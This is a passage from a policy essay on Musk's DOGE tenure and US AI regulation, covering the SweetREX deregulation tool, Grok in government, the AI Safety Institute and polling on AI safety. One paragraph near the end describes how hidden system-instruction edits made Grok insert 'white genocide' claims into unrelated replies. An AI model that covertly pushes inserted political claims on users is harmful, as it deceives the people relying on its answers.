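In July 2025, two months after Musk left, the Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation about an AI tool for cutting federal regulations. In it, DOGE stated that about 100,000 of more than 200,000 rules "can be deleted" and asked agencies to finish their own lists by 1 September, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. DOGE also claimed that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations" (Geek News Central, 2025).

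HUD would not give numbers but said the tool was not meant to replace its staff's judgment. One employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, such as wrongly finding that a rule's language went beyond the law behind it. According to The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*, staff also said the project had begun about three months earlier, which would mean it started at HUD before Musk's departure.

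Documents released in 2026 under a freedom of information request confirm how HUD was supposed to use the tool, called SweetREX after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. It would read every HUD regulation and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting it. Lawyers would review the recommendations and agency staff would decide. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", so an employee who wanted to keep a rule had to explain why in a spreadsheet (FedScoop, *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*). The targets included rules that imposed costs on private companies or limited business innovation (Jacobin, *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation*, 2026).

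DOGE estimated that the tool would cut the time to review 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the 36-hour figure was far too low because such reviews often took weeks. The documents do not show whether HUD repealed any rule based on the tool's output. The claim that half of all federal regulations could be eliminated is therefore evidence of DOGE's goal, and there is little sign so far that the tool achieved it.

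### Grok in the government

DOGE mostly used models made by xAI's competitors. Fox used ChatGPT, the VA tool ran on OpenAI's models, and GSAi used Claude and Llama. This counts against the theory that DOGE existed to put Grok into the government, but several reports say its staff also used Grok.

In April 2025 a source told Reuters that the DOGE team had "heavily" deployed Grok in its cost-cutting, though Reuters could not establish how. In a letter published by Rep. Beyer's office, a group of lawmakers said that a DOGE staff member who also worked for SpaceX had reportedly built an AI assistant for his colleagues on xAI's Grok-2 model and hosted it on his own website.

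On 23 May, a week before Musk left, three people told Reuters that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyze government data (*Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns*). Reuters also reported that DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. A department spokesperson denied this in a reply recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, saying, "DOGE hasn’t pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products." That month, the department cut off its employees' access to all commercial AI tools because it suspected some of them of using the tools improperly with sensitive data, so any push for Grok there does not seem to have got far.

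The main conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part "personally and substantially" in an official matter that affects the employee's own finances. It covers special government employees such as Musk, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Musk could therefore keep xAI, but he could not help an agency decide to buy or adopt Grok. He might have broken the law if he told a department to use Grok, but not if a DOGE engineer chose it without being asked.

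The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined DOGE's ethics records in *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026). It identified 206 DOGE personnel in the Executive Office of the President, 27 of them special government employees. The White House did not provide their financial disclosures. The auditors could not describe Musk's position from official records, and he did not answer the two letters they sent through Tesla.

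xAI's large government deals came after he had left. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already urged the Pentagon to keep its AI contracting competitive, citing the reports about Grok (Reuters, *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, about a week after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. In September the General Services Administration agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each.

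Neither deal is good evidence of favoritism. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received Pentagon contracts with the same ceiling, and other AI companies had offered agencies their products at token prices. Musk and Trump were also feuding in July. Musk would have breached the conflict-of-interest statute only if he had worked on one of these deals while still in government, and no public evidence shows that he did.

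### The AI Safety Institute

DOGE's most direct effect on AI safety may have been on the government staff who tested frontier models. The AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old when Trump took office, and its director left in early February 2025. Later that month, Axios reported that the institute's parent agency, NIST, was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. New offices have many such employees, and staff at the institute expected to be among those dismissed.

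Accounts of what happened next conflict: one in March described the institute as spared, and another in April described it as gutted. Both could be accurate if the first covered only dismissals and the second covered all departures, since employees who resigned after months of threats or took the "Fork in the Road" offer would not be counted as fired. The institute was still working in the fall of 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could hardly have done without technical staff. It most likely avoided the mass dismissal that staff had feared in February but still lost people, though it is unclear how many.

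It is also hard to say who was responsible. The pressure to shed probationary workers came from the government-wide campaign that DOGE led with the personnel office, but the Commerce Department formally decided whom to dismiss. The humanities case shows that an agency head's signature can hide a decision made by DOGE, but no evidence comparable to those emails has come out about the institute. The Commerce Department was also one of ten agencies that, by late July 2026, had not given the GAO the information it requested about DOGE personnel. DOGE can fairly be blamed for the threat to the institute's staff, but the evidence does not show that Musk or his team singled out the institute.

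The name change is easier to attribute, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the switch to CAISI in June 2025, a few days after Musk left the government. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed office continued to test models, with more emphasis on national security and foreign competitors.

xAI signed its own testing agreement with the office later than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Musk's company therefore now submits models to an office whose staff his cost-cutting campaign had threatened.

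The staffing question came up again in 2026, when the White House began drafting its order on pre-release review and critics argued that DOGE had weakened the teams needed to carry it out. They have a point about expertise, because people who can test a model for dangerous abilities are scarce and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. But the signed order left the choice of models to the NSA, so the government's capacity for review no longer depended on the Commerce Department's office alone.

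## Whether Musk's closeness to Trump helped or hurt AI safety

In November 2024, some people who feared an AI catastrophe thought Musk's access to Trump was the best thing that had happened to their cause in years. Within three months, others accused him of no longer talking about the risk. Critics later blamed him for part of the damage to federal AI oversight.

### The hope in late 2024

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, is president of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 pause letter. He spoke at the Web Summit in Lisbon a week after the election. Davies, in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, reports Tegmark's view that Musk's influence could lead to more safety standards if Trump listened to Musk and not to the party's anti-regulation wing. As evidence, Tegmark cited Musk's break with Sam Altman and Google to support SB 1047. He wasn't troubled by the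 coming repeal of Biden's order, which he called "quite weak regulation". He wanted binding national standards because he thought nothing else would stop American companies from racing to build machines they couldn't control.

Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson asked him on stage whether Musk could move Trump toward stricter policy. "I hope so," he replied, according to Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation*. He thought it was "just a matter of education", since no politician wants "some new weird machine species" to dominate humanity. That now looks too optimistic, because by September 2026 Trump had heard warnings from the heads of leading AI companies and still said the dangers would not happen.

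Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, started a petition to make Musk Trump's special adviser on AI. It sought 10,000 signatures within a month, according to MacKenzie's *New Campaign Calls for Musk's Appointment as Advisor on AI*. David Robusto, an ARI analyst quoted in Feiner's *The push for Elon Musk to lead American AI policy*, made a fuller argument. He conceded that Musk had hardly said which policies he wanted, apart from a dedicated safety agency, but thought public debate could therefore still shape Musk's views. He also hoped Musk would at least spare NIST, the AI Safety Institute's parent agency, when cutting the government. The petition called for "proper mechanisms" to handle Musk's conflicts of interest.

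The hopeful case depended on Musk still caring about AI risk, Trump listening to him about it, and Musk using his influence to address it. For example, Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, told Fortune (2024) that Trump might ask Musk whom he wanted to run the AI Safety Institute.

In Anchorage Daily News' *Musk's AI nightmares could blunt Trump's tech ambitions*, Olson expected Musk to put ideology before money, partly because looser rules would help his competitors as much as xAI. She wrote that if Trump repealed Biden's AI order, he would replace it with a similar one that still required safety checks, but the order he signed in January 2025 required none. GZERO Media's *How will Trump 2.0 impact AI?* more accurately guessed that policy would "err on the side of unregulated markets" despite Musk.

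The AI Policy Institute, which Time describes as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, produced polling in support of a larger role for Musk. It found that 62% of voters wanted the administration to focus on Musk's AI proposals, while 11% preferred those of the investor Marc Andreessen. Among Republicans, 76% preferred Musk's views and 81% wanted him to devote "significant time" to AI policy.

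These figures suggest that Republican voters would have tolerated stricter rules if Musk had argued for them. They are weaker evidence that voters had chosen between two policy programs, because Musk was far more famous than Andreessen and most people would have known the two men's AI policies mainly from the pollster's description. The poll also couldn't show whether Musk intended to promote the proposals it attributed to him.

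### The charge of neglect

As Trump returned to office, Transformer, which covers AI policy, published those figures in an article accusing Musk of wasting his chance. Musk did not appear to have posted about AI policy since the election. Trump was giving the AI jobs to people who had dismissed safety concerns, and Andreessen was reportedly helping with appointments across the administration. Given Musk's estimate of the risk, Transformer called his silence "a stunning abdication of responsibility". It urged him to press for officials who took catastrophic risks seriously, and perhaps to take over the AI half of David Sacks's job.

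Olson had changed her mind by 24 January. *Musk's abrupt silence on AI concerns is deafening* attributed Musk's failure to defend Biden's order to political convenience and his business interests. The order's reporting rules were compulsory, although Olson wrote that it couldn't force companies to do anything. She also wrongly wrote that Musk had kept quiet about Stargate, which he had attacked within hours of its announcement. But his attack tends to support her argument, because it was about the companies' finances and not the danger of so much new computing power.

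Musk may have had less influence over AI than his critics assumed. Transformer thought this unlikely, given his power at DOGE, and CleanTechnica's *Has Musk Given Up On AI Regulation?* (2025) remarked that he "usually gets what he wants out of Trump". But his power to cut staff did not carry over to AI policy, where other people held the jobs. The Week's *AI* summarizes an account in The Verge that credits Sacks's advice for the repeal of Biden's order, looser controls on chip exports and the threats to sue states. Musk also lost the fights over AI that he took up in 2025, on Stargate and the Abu Dhabi data center.

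That reply explains why Musk might have failed, but the accusation is that he didn't try. He may have argued for safety rules in private, but his complaint about the Abu Dhabi deal reached the newspapers within weeks, and a serious campaign to keep the reporting rules would probably have leaked too. He also had options that didn't depend on persuading the president. The AI Safety Institute's director left in early February, creating the kind of vacancy Thierer had described, and there is no public sign that Musk proposed a successor. Robusto had hoped Musk would spare NIST, but Musk was leading the campaign that threatened its staff.

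### An AI company owner close to the rules

Reid Hoffman's warning about Musk's stake in xAI concerned Musk's motives and extended to government contracts and technology exports, as Goldman reported. Hoffman also has a financial interest, since his venture capital firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic. In October 2025 he called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and criticized unnamed labs for "bots that sometimes go full-fascist", according to Fortune (2025). He was presumably referring to Grok.

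Such conflicts predate Musk. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, began chairing a national commission on AI in 2018 while still a technical adviser to Google's parent company. He also served on a Pentagon advisory board, and when critics objected, he said screening kept him away from any business between the Pentagon and Google. Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Goldman that the problem was much bigger than one man. The safeguards that applied to Musk are harder to judge because the White House did not give auditors DOGE's financial disclosures.

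Musk's defenders can point to his support for SB 1047, which would have bound xAI too. This is good evidence that he would accept rules that applied equally to his company and its rivals. It is weaker evidence about whether he would seek favors for a single company, which was a large part of Hoffman's worry. Musk's reported threat over the Abu Dhabi deal failed, but it fits Hoffman's prediction well.

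*Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a political opponent of Musk, lists benefits that his businesses allegedly received during his 130 days in government, including federal contracts and an end to enforcement actions. The report covers all his companies, so it is more relevant to whether he mixed public office with business than to whether he shaped AI rules.

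Goldman's sources had also feared a crackdown on xAI's competitors. In 2026 the administration tried to label one of them, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk", but no public evidence connects Musk to that decision. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes it to Anthropic's refusal to change its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The contract dispute is enough to explain the decision.

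### The case that he did damage

*What next for artificial intelligence after the Trump-Musk blowup*, a Washington Examiner commentary published just after the two men fell out, gives Musk a large share of the responsibility for deregulation. It says that his endorsement and money brought "a corps of technologists" into government, including Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, and that within five months this group had dismantled Biden's safety framework, converted the AI Safety Institute, scrapped a planned expansion of export controls and overridden state efforts to restrain AI models. The last claim was wrong, since the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws a few weeks later.

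The commentary, which was not written by a safety campaigner, expressed concern that the hands-off strategy would unravel without Musk. But the strategy survived his departure, since the Action Plan and the order against state AI laws both came later. Sacks and his colleagues evidently didn't need Musk's protection to continue it.

They may still have needed Musk to get into the administration, but most had other routes. The investor Peter Thiel had supported Trump for years and Andreessen joined during the campaign, as Timothy B. Lee and the policy analyst Dean Ball discussed on Understanding AI in December 2024. Transformer describes Michael Kratsios as closely linked to Thiel, and Krishnan came from Andreessen's firm. The way Musk ran Twitter after buying it may have drawn other founders toward Trump, though it is very hard to say how many would have moved anyway.

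In *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'*, Salvaggio (2025) describes another kind of damage, writing that DOGE cut off funding for academic research into AI bias while it was installing commercial models across the government. Whoever controls such a model can alter its answers by changing its hidden instructions, without users noticing. In May 2025, for example, after someone edited Grok's instructions, it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball. Salvaggio gives no figures for the research cuts, and his subject is bias and political control rather than catastrophic risk. But such hidden changes would also matter to anyone who relied on a model for security work.

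### Whether he made AI safety partisan

Polls show little sign that Musk's name made AI safety a partisan issue by turning one party's voters away from it. In June 2024, before Musk endorsed Trump, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred a careful approach to AI over developing it as fast as possible, Time reported.

The best later evidence is a survey of 1,202 adults that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Musk had left DOGE only two months earlier, so any backlash against him should still have been strong. Majorities in both parties favored all five AI regulation proposals in the survey, which came from Congress, even though respondents found the argument that regulation would harm innovation plausible.

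The pattern held in 2026. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards, and that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Because the questions differed across these surveys, they can't measure a trend precisely, and they didn't test reactions to Musk's name. But they make a large partisan split among voters unlikely.

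Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025, and Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". But Sacks's main target was Anthropic, which he accused of scaring people to get rules that suited it. Musk's association with AI safety seems unlikely to have caused that hostility. If anything, it should have made the subject more respectable among Republicans.

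Both parties were also divided internally. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts how Republican leaders twice failed to attach a ban on state AI laws to must-pass bills. On the left, safety advocates clashed with progressives who gave little weight to extinction risk in the North Carolina and California primaries, according to *AI populism's safety problem* (Hashim).

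### What would probably have happened without him

The evidence only partly supports the premise that Musk still cared about the risk. He kept warning about it, and in May 2026 xAI agreed to give the government early access to its models, on the same day as Google and Microsoft. His peer-review proposal in July was a real safety measure, but it left the companies in charge. It followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which some lawmakers called for more regulation, Fortune reported. Musk could have made the proposal because he was worried about the risk or because he hoped to avoid stricter rules for his company.

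Even a determined effort by Musk to save the reporting rules would probably have failed, because Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order. Musk had a better chance of protecting the testing staff or influencing who led them, so the argument that he neglected AI safety is strongest there.

DOGE's threat to those staff is also the harm that Musk himself most likely caused. Another Republican administration might have cut the civil service, but probably not so fast or in the same way. Kate Conger, a New York Times reporter, said in Lisbon that Musk's cuts at Twitter, where he got rid of about 75% of the staff, were "really a model" for his plans in government. The harm was limited, because the renamed institute still took on testing of new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026.

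Musk deserves little credit for the administration's turn toward pre-release review that spring. Platformer attributes it to Mythos, which alarmed officials who had dismissed such fears a year earlier. Given Sacks's opposition, the May signing would probably have been delayed even without Musk's disputed phone call. The September accord would most likely have gone ahead without him, with five signatures instead of six.

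Musk's campaign money is the hardest part to assess. If it decided the 2024 election, he bears some responsibility for everything Trump then did on AI, whatever advice Musk gave afterward. Kamala Harris would probably have kept Biden's order. Trump won all seven swing states, so probably no single donor was decisive, but nobody can rule it out.
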